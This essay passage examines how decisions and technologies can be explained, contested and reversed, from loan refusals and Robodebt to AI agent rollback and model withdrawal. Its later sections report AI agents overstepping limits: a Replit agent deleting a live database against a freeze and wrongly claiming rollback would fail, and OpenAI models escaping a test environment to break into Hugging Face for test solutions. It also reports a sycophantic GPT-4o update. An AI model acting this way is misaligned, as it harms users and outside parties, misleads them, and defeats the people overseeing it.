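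The repository still needs a construction licence. Andra applied in January 2023, and the safety authority, ASNR, published its opinion, *Avis n° 2025-AV-016*, in November 2025. One of its commissioners, Olivier Dubois, told a parliamentary hearing that the application was good enough for a public inquiry but that Andra would have to add to it later, according to the Assemblée nationale's record. The authority's president had stepped aside from all decisions on waste because he used to work at Andra, a sensible precaution given what Collingridge called the Kehoe problem.

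ASNR then declared the application complete in a letter, *Demande d'autorisation de création de l'installation nucléaire de base Cigéo* (2026). Parliament's technology assessment office registered its evaluation, *L'évaluation de la demande d'autorisation de création (DAC) de Cigéo* by Amblard and Salmon (2026), on 18 June 2026. World Nuclear News' *Regulator approves safety case for French repository* places the public inquiry in the second half of 2026. After the inquiry, a decree may authorise construction, but the first operating permission would cover only the pilot phase.

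If Parliament refused to continue after that phase, France would still have the waste, mostly in surface stores. These are easy to inspect and to empty, but people have to look after them indefinitely. Stopping would be realistic only if the government had maintained those stores and kept funding research on other ways to manage the waste.

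## Explanations and a say for affected people

French law requires the government to return to Parliament before Cigéo can move beyond its pilot phase, so the people who live above the site will have representatives voting on it. A woman refused a bank loan has no similar representation. She can ask the bank to explain its decision and reconsider, but how much this helps depends on what the bank has to tell her and whether anyone there can change the result. In this section, a system is intelligible if people understand it well enough to assess, contest or change its decisions about them. Reversal means overturning one of those decisions or withdrawing the system. Contestability is the practical ability of affected people to challenge a decision or a design and get it changed.

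### What a refused applicant needs to know

The applicant might want to know how the bank's model works, why it scored her too low, what would change the result, or who can overturn it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose that an explanation should help her understand the decision, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what to change next time. They argue that a bank can do all this without explaining the model's internal logic, by giving her a counterfactual explanation, which states what facts would have had to be different to change the result. In their example, the bank tells a rejected applicant who earns £30,000 that it would have lent to her if she had earned £45,000.

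An invented scoring rule helps to compare this with other explanations. Suppose the bank calculates

score = 2 × income + 5 × years in current job − 3 × debts

with income and debts in thousands of pounds, and lends to anyone who scores at least 64. The applicant earns £30,000, has been in her job for two years and, according to the bank's records, owes £12,000. Her score is 60 + 10 − 36 = 34, which is 30 too low.

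A full description of this rule takes one line, and she could use it to check the sum and work out every way to pass. But a real lender's model may combine hundreds of variables. A full description of that model would be of little use to her, since even researchers who study the inside of large models can explain only some of the models' steps.

A list of the main factors is shorter. Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give refused applicants the main reasons for the refusal. To rank those reasons, the bank has to compare her with somebody. Suppose the average applicant earns £38,000 and owes £6,000, while the average successful applicant earns £44,000 and owes £7,000. Both have been in the same job for six years. The table shows how many points she loses compared with each average.

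| Factor | Against the average applicant | Against the average successful applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 16 | 28 |
| Years in job | 20 | 20 |
| Debts | 18 | 15 |

The bank chooses which of two accurate lists the customer sees. One ranks her income as the most important factor, and the other ranks it as the least important.

A counterfactual explanation avoids this comparison, but the bank has to choose which counterfactual to give. She would have got the loan with an income of £45,000, debts of £2,000 or eight years in her job. An income of £36,000 combined with debts of £6,000 would also have been enough. Wachter and colleagues think the bank should ideally describe the smallest change that leads to a loan. But they think several counterfactuals will often help more than one, because some facts are easier to change than others.

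A true counterfactual could also mislead the applicant. The figure of £45,000 holds only if nothing else changes. If she finds a new employer who pays her that much, her years in the job fall to zero and her score is 90 + 0 − 36 = 54, so the bank refuses her again. She would need £50,000 in the new job. Wachter and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest calculating changes in income and career together.

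The choice of counterfactual matters even more if she wants to contest the decision. Suppose she owes only £2,000, because she paid off a £10,000 car loan last year and nobody updated the record. If the bank mentions her debts, she will see that she was refused only because of the error. If it mentions only her income, she may seek a pay rise instead of a correction. She therefore needs a copy of the data as well as an explanation. A counterfactual about income also wouldn't reveal that a model lowered her score because of her postcode, and she couldn't learn from any of these explanations who has the power to reconsider the decision.

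### The ruling on a €10 phone contract

Europe's main law on such explanations is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. They may also give their view and contest the decision. In 2017 Wachter and colleagues argued that these provisions did not amount to a legally binding right to an explanation, but the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that they do (case C-203/22).

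An Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer identified as CK because an automated assessment by the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit too poor. According to the judgment, reproduced in the legal database BAILII, Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that contradicted the refusal by showing she had very good credit.

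An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the firm had broken the law. The ruling was final, but the city authority in Vienna that was supposed to enforce it decided that the firm had already said enough. CK went to court again. The new court appointed an expert, who thought the firm should give her at least four things:

- the personal data it had used
- the mathematical formula
- the value it had given her for each factor
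- the ranges within which different data received the same value

So that she could check these, the expert wanted her to have a list of scores the firm had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice of the European Union found that people in her position have "a genuine right to an explanation". The firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. It can't plead that the calculation is too complex. But the court also held that a formula, or a detailed account of every step, would not be concise and intelligible enough. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be appropriate. This is close to what Wachter and colleagues proposed.

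If a firm believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The ruling overrides an Austrian provision that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret.

A short explanation is easier to read than the expert's list but harder to check. CK had already received one that did not match the result. The court required Dun & Bradstreet to explain the difference and pointed out that she has a separate right to see her data. But she still can't check whether a plain description matches the model. Only an authority or court with access to the model could do that for her. Most people would have tried another phone company rather than pursue the case, which took more than five years to get from the final Austrian ruling to the judgment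 in Luxembourg and then returned to Vienna.

A business cannot always escape these rules by buying a score from another firm and making the final decision itself. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court of Justice decided in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the business "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The GDPR right still does not cover a decision in which an employee seriously considers the application and treats the score as one piece of evidence.

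### Article 86 and the Omnibus

Article 86 of the AI Act, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, covers some of these mixed decisions. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, even if a person makes the final choice. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

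| | GDPR | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Which decisions | Those a computer makes alone, including scores that others rely on heavily | Those based on a listed high-risk AI system, even if a person decides |
| Who must explain | The organisation that controls the data | The organisation that uses the system |
| What it must explain | How it used her data to reach the result | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |
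| Right to contest | Yes | None in the article itself |

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* lists several exceptions to the right: safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, restrictions under EU or national law, and cases in which other EU law already provides the right. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc before lawmakers adopted the Act questioned what Article 86 would add to the GDPR, but argued that it could still be useful. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which had campaigned for the right, insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 does not clearly guarantee this, because a bank could describe the main elements of its decision without saying what would have changed the result.

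It is also unclear when people can start to use the right. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, on high-risk systems. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for uses that include creditworthiness assessment. But the Omnibus did not amend Article 86, which the European Commission's *Article 86* page places in Chapter IX, under "Remedies". The right therefore seems to apply from 2 August 2026, the general starting date in Holistic AI's *Article 113*.

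The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. So until December 2027, a bank can argue that it has no high-risk system to explain. The applicant can answer that the Act's list already names credit scoring, and that lawmakers would have explicitly delayed Article 86 if they had wanted to. Her reading is reasonable, but she may need a court to confirm it.

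Older systems may remain outside the Act for much longer because it exempts high-risk systems already on the market. Under the exemption's current wording, the whole Act applies to "operators" of such systems only after a significant change in the design, and operators include organisations that use a system. Read literally, this would also free a bank with an old model from Article 86. The exemption also covers a bank that buys the same unchanged model after the deadline, if the maker sold at least one unit before then. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

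The Omnibus also affects the employees who would have to explain a decision. The Act used to require organisations to do their best to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, organisations must now help staff develop that understanding but need not guarantee any particular level. An applicant who phones her bank may therefore reach an employee who knows little more about the score than she does.

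### How well people use explanations

The law is based on the assumption that a concise, clear explanation will help the person who receives it. She may well feel helped, but that feeling is weak evidence that she understands the decision.

In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil first asked 16 Yale graduate students to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and helicopters. The students then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of these devices worked and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, and fell further after they tried to answer a question about a critical part of the mechanism. Undergraduates showed the same pattern, but the drop was much smaller or absent for facts, film plots and procedures such as baking a cake. People were particularly overconfident about devices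 whose parts they could see. A list of three clear factors might likewise make a loan decision seem easier to understand than it is, although Rozenblit and Keil did not test this.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, describes a series of experiments testing whether simpler models improve people's judgment. The researchers recruited 3,800 people online and showed most of them a model that predicted the prices of New York flats. Versions of the model differed only in whether they used two features or eight and whether they showed their calculation. People who saw the two-feature calculation were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they did not follow its advice more closely when that would have helped them. People who saw the calculation were worse at noticing large mistakes, such as an inflated price for a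 flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra detail overloaded them. In the last experiment, a warning about unusual flats largely removed this disadvantage.

More recent studies have let people question a system instead of only reading about it. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), Gaole He and colleagues asked 306 online participants to judge loan applications with an AI adviser. Some saw its explanations on a dashboard, while others could ask for them in a conversation. Those who could ask reported trusting the system more and understood it somewhat better, but both groups followed its advice too often when it was wrong. This over-reliance grew when a large language model ran the conversation. Gaole He and colleagues suggest that the explanations gave people the illusion that Rozenblit and Keil described.

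In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people had more confidence in a model's answers when its explanations were longer, although the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. If a bank used a language model to write its refusal letters, long explanations could therefore make applicants more willing to accept a mistaken refusal.

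Most of these participants were advising, predicting or choosing, and had nothing personal to lose. In 2023, Mireia Yurrita and colleagues asked 267 people to imagine that an algorithm had decided on their loan, which is closer to an applicant's situation. Explanations improved their opinion of the information they received, and a chance to contest the decision improved their opinion of the procedure. Human oversight had no detectable effect on either. But the study measured only how fair the process seemed. To find out whether explanations help people in practice, researchers would have to give different kinds of explanation to people whom a lender had actually refused, and record how many found errors and got the decision changed.

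### Whether the reviewer can change anything

Under the GDPR, a person who faces a fully automated decision can usually ask for a human to intervene. The human who intervenes may have very little control over the system. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame the human operator nearest to a complicated system when it fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank. This misled them, and they shut off pumps that the reactor needed. Early newspaper reports blamed human error, although the plant's managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe where the trouble began.

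Elish writes about accidents, but an employee who reviews loan refusals could be in a similar position. Suppose she sees a score and a short explanation but can't inspect the data or run the model again. She has a strong incentive to agree with the model. If she overrides it and the customer defaults, her manager will ask why, but probably nobody will find out if she confirms a mistaken refusal.

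Researchers on contestability by design try to prevent this by planning for disputes before a system goes into use. *Contestable AI by Design* (Kars Alfrink and colleagues, 2022) collects such measures, including explanations, requests for human review, and tools that let affected people or outside organisations examine a system. The loan applicant's refusal letter, for example, could include her data and the name of the team that handles disputes. A reviewer could correct the debt to £2,000, run the model again and approve the loan without asking permission. The bank would then search for other customers with the same outdated record, because most of them will not complain.

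American health insurance shows that few people may use a formal right of appeal. The health policy organisation KFF found that people with federal marketplace plans appealed against fewer than 1 per cent of claim denials in 2023. On appeal, insurers upheld 56 per cent of these denials and reversed the rest. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the other denials may have been sounder. Still, a body that reviews only appealed denials learns very little about the others.

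### What Robodebt's victims could see and challenge

Australia's Robodebt scheme used averaging that made people appear to have hidden income. The averaging was simple arithmetic, and anyone could have followed it if the government had explained it clearly.

From 2016 the system sent letters, at times about 20,000 a week, asking people to confirm or correct an income figure from the tax office. Many recipients did not realise that the agency would spread this figure evenly over the year if they did not reply. To correct it, they often needed payslips from jobs they had left years before. The government had in effect moved the burden of proof from the agency to the person it accused. Early letters also left out the phone number of the line that could have helped.

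By early 2017 journalists and a volunteer campaign called Not My Debt had worked out what was happening and explained it publicly. Legal advice from 2014 was more important, but it was still secret. Lawyers in one of the responsible departments had advised that using averaged income in this way did not comply with social security law. Even a perfect explanation of the algorithm would have shown a claimant only how the agency had calculated her debt, not that the agency had no right to demand it.

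People could ask the agency for an internal review and then go to a tribunal, but a successful challenge did not stop the agency from sending letters to others. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on that tribunal, decided that averaging did not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the system. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other claimants could not easily learn of his.

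In 2019 Madeleine Masterton took the government to the Federal Court with help from Victoria Legal Aid, a public legal service. The agency cancelled her debt before a judge could rule on whether it was lawful. Victoria Legal Aid then supported Deanna Amato, whose tax refund of about A$1,700 the government had taken. The government conceded Amato's case in November 2019.

A Royal Commission reported in 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The government had by then repaid most of the money, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. But the Commission had heard from two mothers whose sons killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

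Robodebt's victims would have gained more from different institutions than from a better explanation. The system might have ended in 2017 if the tribunal had published its decisions, or if a ruling against the method had required the agency to suspend it in all cases.

### Printers who helped design their tools

All these remedies apply after somebody has built the system. In Scandinavia in the 1970s, trade unions and computer scientists studied how workers could bargain over new technology, and found that little was left to bargain about by the time employers bought a system. In 1981 the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union and researchers in Sweden and Denmark therefore began designing an alternative. They named the project UTOPIA, a Swedish acronym for "training, technology and products from the perspective of the quality of work".

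Newspapers were about to replace manual page layout with computers. The researchers began with the usual technical descriptions, but the typographers could not connect these with their work. So the group built mock-ups from cardboard and plywood. Pelle Ehn and Morten Kyng, two of the researchers, later described an empty box labelled "desktop laser printer". The typographers acted out a day's work with the mock-ups, noticed what was missing and moved things around. They could criticise a machine before it existed, and they did not have to learn to program. The mock-ups came much closer to meeting Winner's rule on intelligibility than a manual would have, and changing them cost almost nothing because nobody had built anything expensive.

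The group's ideas influenced a layout system from the Swedish publisher Liber, which the Stockholm newspaper *Aftonbladet* tested. In his 1992 essay *Citizen Virtues in a Technological Order*, Winner praised the project as an example of people without technical training taking part in design. But the typographers had no say in whether newspapers would computerise, and their union did not represent the journalists, who also had an interest in who would lay out the pages. Within a few years, cheap desktop publishing software allowed journalists and editors to do much of the layout themselves, and the typographers' improvements to their tools did not secure their jobs.

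Genus and Stirling object more generally that public engagement can remain marginal because the important commitments are made elsewhere, often earlier. An institution that invites people to take part on its own terms may reinforce decisions it has already made. They add that writing on responsible innovation seldom provides for differences in power.

This is a serious objection to events where the organisers decide the questions and can ignore the answers. It is weaker against UTOPIA, because the typographers took part through a union that could negotiate and strike. Loan applicants have no such organisation. They don't know one another, and most don't know in advance that a bank will refuse them. A bank that invited twenty customers to discuss its scoring rule might learn something useful, but it could ignore them without risk. The customers would have more influence if a consumer organisation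 chose the participants and the bank had to publish its reasons for rejecting any proposal, and more still if a regulator could delay the system until those reasons were published.

### Whether tested reliability is enough

The philosopher Alex John London argues, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), that people often have good reason to rely on things nobody can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they still do not fully know why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible theories have also led medicine to adopt harmful treatments. London concludes that doctors should ask whether careful tests have shown a system is accurate for a particular use, because if they insist on an explanation, they may choose a less accurate system and harm their patients.

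This is persuasive for a medical diagnosis, and the experiments on flats support his suspicion of explanations that only seem to help. Testing would also have exposed Robodebt early, because an official could have checked a few hundred averaged debts against real payslips and found how many were wrong.

A bank can't test its refusals as easily as a hospital can test a diagnosis. Suppose its model approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 570 of the 600 repay. The bank never learns whether the other 400 would have repaid. If 100 of them would have, the model made the right decision in 870 cases. If 320 would have, it was right in only 650. The bank's records would be the same in both cases, so it could find out only by lending to some of the people the model rejects.

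The bank and the applicant may also want different things from the test. Doctors test a drug to see whether it helps the people who take it, while a lender tests a model to see whether it reduces losses. A model can do that well and still refuse reliable borrowers from a poor district. Even a model that is right 99 times in 100 can wrongly refuse a woman whose record lists a repaid loan as unpaid. She needs a way to correct the record, and the public needs evidence that the model works and treats people fairly.

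### Auditors, unions and courts

Few applicants have the time or training to examine a model, so someone else may have to do it for them. An auditor can compare thousands of decisions and find a pattern that no applicant could see in her own refusal. The European Union's AI Office supervises some AI systems directly. It can order access to those systems and explanations of them, and it can appoint independent auditors. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents about an AI system through the national market supervisor, which must ask the company for them if necessary. This requires countries to have appointed their supervisors, and several had not finished doing so when the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed the timetable in 2026.

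New York City's experience shows how an audit rule can fail. Since 2023, employers there have had to commission an annual bias audit of certain automated hiring tools and publish the results. Lucas Wright and colleagues examined 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found only 18 published audits. Employers decide for themselves whether their tool falls under the law, so an outsider could not tell whether an employer without a published audit had broken the law or was not covered by it.

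Unions have an advantage over auditors because their members keep them informed and can put pressure on the employer. Since 2021, German law has treated an outside expert as necessary when a works council, the body elected to represent a company's employees, has to assess an AI system. The employer normally pays for the expert. A British drivers' union supported drivers who said that Uber's software had dismissed them. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in some of these dismissals had been little more than symbolic, and ordered Uber to explain the decisions.

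A court can sometimes stop the use of a model without understanding it. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to combine data from different agencies and pick out people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government refused to disclose the risk model, saying that people could use it to avoid detection. Civil rights groups and the trade union federation FNV sued. In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, partly because nobody outside the government could check how the system worked. The judges had not seen the model either, and they counted this against the government. The people SyRI had flagged did not have to bring the case themselves, and many may not have known they were on its list.

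## What can be undone in an AI system

The court in The Hague could end the use of SyRI, but it could not undo an investigation that the system had already prompted. People can reverse some layers of an AI system far more completely than others. Reversal here means restoring an earlier state where that is possible, and otherwise stopping the system, withdrawing it or offsetting its effects. An agent, a model that uses other software to carry out tasks, may change files or send payments. The model behind it either runs on a company's servers or is published for anyone to copy, and much of its behaviour comes from its training data.

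### One task with three actions

Suppose a letting agency in Dublin uses an AI agent to handle repair bills, and a plumber's bill for €600 arrives. The agent notes in a tenant's file that she damaged the pipes, emails her to say that €600 will come out of her deposit, and pays the plumber. An hour later the manager discovers that the plumber sent the bill to the wrong agency.

| Action | Who can reverse it | How fast | What may remain |
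|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the file | The agency | Seconds, if it kept a copy | Lost edits by other people |
| Sending the email | Nobody, though the agency can send a correction | Minutes | Whatever the tenant did after reading it |
| Paying the bill | The plumber, by refunding it | Days, if he agrees | Fees, or a dispute |

The file is easy to repair if the software saved a snapshot, a copy of the data at a particular moment, before the agent began. Going back to a saved state is called rollback. But if a colleague has since recorded a rent payment in the same file, restoring the whole snapshot will erase her work too.

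For the email and the payment, the manager needs compensating actions, which are new actions that offset earlier ones. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that a compensating action is a separate operation that can itself fail and may not reverse every consequence. The plumber may have spent the money. If the tenant has already borrowed €600, they will still owe interest after an apology. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, call this a phantom compensation and give the example of a company that withdraws an offer after a supplier has acted on it.

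### Holding actions back

It is often better to delay an action than to compensate for it. In a staged commit, the agent edits a copy of the file and puts the email and the payment in an outbox. The software then checks the whole task. If the task passes, the software saves the edit and releases the email and payment. Otherwise, it discards all three, so the tenant never hears about the mistake.

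*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows why the check should cover the whole task. In its example, an agent investigating a computer failure reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and drafts a message to the engineers on call. Each step looks reasonable, but the message may reveal the key. In tests on 45 risky tasks of this kind, agents without protection broke the rules every time. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14 in time, and the team's own system, Cordon, stopped all 45. The team also designed the test, so the result shows that the method can work but is weak evidence of how often it would work in an ordinary office.

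*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) compares staging with other methods. The researchers told the software to send an email only if the rest of a task succeeded, then made the task fail a hundred times in each of five ways.

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensating actions only | 400 |
| Restoring a saved state and trying again | 200 |
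| Holding the email until the task succeeds | 0 |
| Holding emails, but with this one wrongly classified | 300 |

Every method also delivered all 500 of the emails it should have sent. Two older techniques also sent no unwanted emails, although they needed more custom code for each tool. Because the researchers caused the failures deliberately, these figures do not predict how often real agents will send unwanted emails. The last row shows that the protection depends on a programmer correctly marking which actions are irreversible.

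Staging has other limits. The software has to release the email and the payment one after the other, and the second may fail after the first has gone. The agency should therefore make the payment first, because it can still rewrite an unsent email. Some actions can't wait. As Trofimov and Novikov note, an agent negotiating a price has to send an offer to learn how the other side responds. A check also helps only if it can detect the mistake. The plumber's bill looked genuine, and a manager who approves a hundred items a day might have let it through.

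*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends sorting actions by how far people can compensate for them, and requiring explicit authorisation when they can't. The agency could let the agent edit files freely but require approval before it writes to tenants about money. The Business Times' *Agentic AI needs an undo button* similarly proposes that companies decide how much freedom to give an agent by how well they could recover from its mistakes. This is a sensible rule for a company's own losses, but it protects the tenant only if the company counts her losses too.

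### When nobody knows what happened

Suppose the connection fails just after the agent sends the payment, so no confirmation arrives. The agent's software must then act with no record of whether the plumber received the money.

| Response | If the payment went through | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Pay again | The plumber gets €1,200 | The plumber gets €600 |
| Assume it worked | The plumber gets €600 | The plumber gets nothing |
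| Cancel the task and order a refund | The refund offsets the payment | The agency receives €600 it never paid |

Each response is wrong in one of the two cases. The usual solution is to attach the same reference number to every attempt so that the payment company can ignore repeats, but this works only if the company supports it. Trofimov and Novikov examined the descriptions of 98,291 tools available to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. Many of the tools carried the standard's labels, which give rough hints about a tool's behaviour but can't fully express any of the guarantees that safe recovery requires.

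*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) explains that most outside services were built for people, who make a few deliberate requests. It proposes that these services accept an identifier for a whole task and be able to reverse everything done under it. The agency could then cancel the task with one request. But it would have to persuade its bank, its email provider and every other service involved to support this, and the tenant would still remember what she had read.

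Rollback can also cause new mistakes. If the manager restores the agent's memory to a point before the payment, the agent will have no record of having paid and may pay again. In an example from *Safe to Resume?* (2026), an agent has a saved list of employees who may receive confidential documents. One of them leaves the company, someone restores the old list, and the agent sends documents to the former employee. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes what an agent has in its context, which its operator can always cut back, from what it has changed in the world, which people can reverse only in part. *ChronoMem* (2026) describes a system that restores an agent's long-term memory when a user asks in plain language, but doesn't reverse changes in outside services.

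Until recently, researchers paid little attention to these problems. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it classified. It considers the objection that most of this information is disposable, so mistakes can simply be overwritten. That is reasonable for a wrong guess about someone's favourite font, but not for a record that authorises payments. The survey counted research works, not products, so rollback may be more common in commercial software.

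### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, a company that lets people build software by describing what they want. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, even though Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. When he asked about recovery, the agent replied that rollback would not work.

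The rollback did work. "It turns out Replit was wrong," Lemkin wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduced. Fortune reported that he recovered the data manually, while a Replit spokesman quoted in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* credited the recovery to the company's saved checkpoints. Both accounts could be true if Lemkin started the restoration himself.

The recovery was possible because the damage stayed inside a database that Replit had earlier copies of. It could still have had side effects, because a Replit rollback also removes the user's later edits and the agent's record of the conversation, according to an explanation quoted by The Stack. A working rollback is also of little use to someone who doesn't know about it, and a less persistent user might have believed the agent and started over. Replit later made the agent consult the company's documentation before answering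 such questions. It also began separating test databases from live ones, which prevents this kind of accident.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents' mistakes spread beyond their operator's own systems. OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could attack computers, and the models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's solutions.

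OpenAI could deal completely with its own systems. It deactivated and encrypted one of the models, an internal research prototype, and closed it to its researchers (OpenAI, 2026). But it could not repair another company's computers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company rebuilt the affected machines, cancelled and replaced stolen credentials, and advised its users to replace their access tokens. It found no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts. Replacing a stolen password makes the old one useless, but nobody can make the contents of a stolen document secret again. OpenAI also found that its models had used accounts on four other services, and it had to notify their owners.

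When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, it still did not know whose model had attacked it, so it could not have asked OpenAI to stop the agents. OpenAI's security staff noticed unusual activity themselves, but by the time the two companies made contact, Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion and begun to investigate. An operator's off switch protects outsiders only if the operator knows what its agents are doing or outsiders can find out who the operator is.

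Delay matters more with agents than with most software. An engineer told TechTarget (*When AI agents go rogue*, 2026) that an agent may base further actions on its first mistake. The same article mentions an intrusion by one of Anthropic's models that went undetected for months. Hugging Face was better placed than most victims would be because it had specialists on hand and could use AI to sort through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours.

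### The flattering update

A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for everyone at once. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT excessively flattering.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company released and withdrew the update. Before the release, some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the standard tests looked good and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so OpenAI went ahead, finishing the release on Friday 25 April. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that the model was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version,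 which took about 24 hours. Free users got the old version back first and paying users later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder (2025).

By Collingridge's standard this decision was highly corrigible, since OpenAI took about two days to recognise the mistake and another two to correct it. OpenAI had used people's thumbs-up ratings to train the update and similar ratings to judge the trial. People often like flattery, so the ratings helped to cause the fault and then to hide it during the trial. A larger trial with the same measurements would probably have missed it too.

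The rollback could not undo conversations that had already happened. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes one in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for encouragement, and ChatGPT replied by celebrating hunger. Someone with a real eating disorder could have received the same answer and acted on it. The flattering replies also stayed in people's chat histories, so if a user continued an old conversation, the restored model would take them as part of its input.

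Only OpenAI could decide to return to an earlier version. Software developers who pay to use its models can often choose a date-stamped version, but only until OpenAI retires it. Ordinary ChatGPT users had no such choice. The company used the same control to withdraw GPT-4o altogether in 2026.

### Published weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't fully undo the release. Anyone can download the file, copy it and run it on a computer that never contacts the developer. The developer can delete its own copy and release a corrected version, but it can't make anyone install the correction, and it usually doesn't know who has the file. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Someone posted them publicly within about a week. Meta asked websites to take them down, but copies kept circulating.

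Each user can roll back an open model more easily than a hosted one. A company that dislikes the latest version can keep running the previous one, which nobody can withdraw, for as long as it has suitable computers. After the GPT-4o episode, a commentator at the Marketing AI Institute remarked that nobody could have rolled back an open model in the same way, but this is true only of the publisher.

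Hugging Face's investigation shows how useful this independence can be. The company first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials and the attackers' data inside the company. Hugging Face hosts open models and has a commercial interest in them, but it said its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

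Open weights therefore make it easier for a user to leave a supplier but harder for a society to withdraw a model. Which of these matters more depends on what the model can do. Nobody needs to recall a model because it writes clumsy summaries. But if a model turns out to give effective help with making a weapon, its publisher cannot take that help away from people who already have a copy. Independence from a supplier, like an easy change of supplier, helps whoever runs the model more than the people whose cases it judges.

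### Removing what a model has learned

Suppose a newspaper wrongly reported that the Dublin tenant had committed fraud, and a developer used the article to train a model. The developer can delete the article from its collection in minutes, but this helps only future models. The existing model doesn't store the article in any single place, because training on it slightly changed a huge number of parameters. Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data.

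The surest method is to train the model again without the article, but for a large model this may cost many millions of euros. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed dividing the training data into separate groups, training a small model on each, and combining their answers. To remove an item, the developer retrains only the small model that learned from it. If there are *S* equal groups and *k* requests fall among them at random, the average share of the training that the developer has to repeat is

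1 − (1 − 1/*S*)ᵏ

If the training data is split into 20 groups, one deletion request means repeating 5 per cent of the training, ten handled together about 40 per cent, and sixty about 95 per cent. Handling sixty requests one at a time would take as much training as building the model three times, so the developer has a reason to process requests in batches, which makes the people who made them wait. The method also suits large language models poorly because these models benefit from learning from all their data together.

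Developers of these models therefore usually adjust the finished model until it stops producing the unwanted information. Several studies suggest that much of the information remains in the model. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger applied such methods to a set of facts and then retrained the models on some of those facts. The models regained 88 per cent of their original accuracy on the other facts, which nobody could have guessed from the ones used in retraining.

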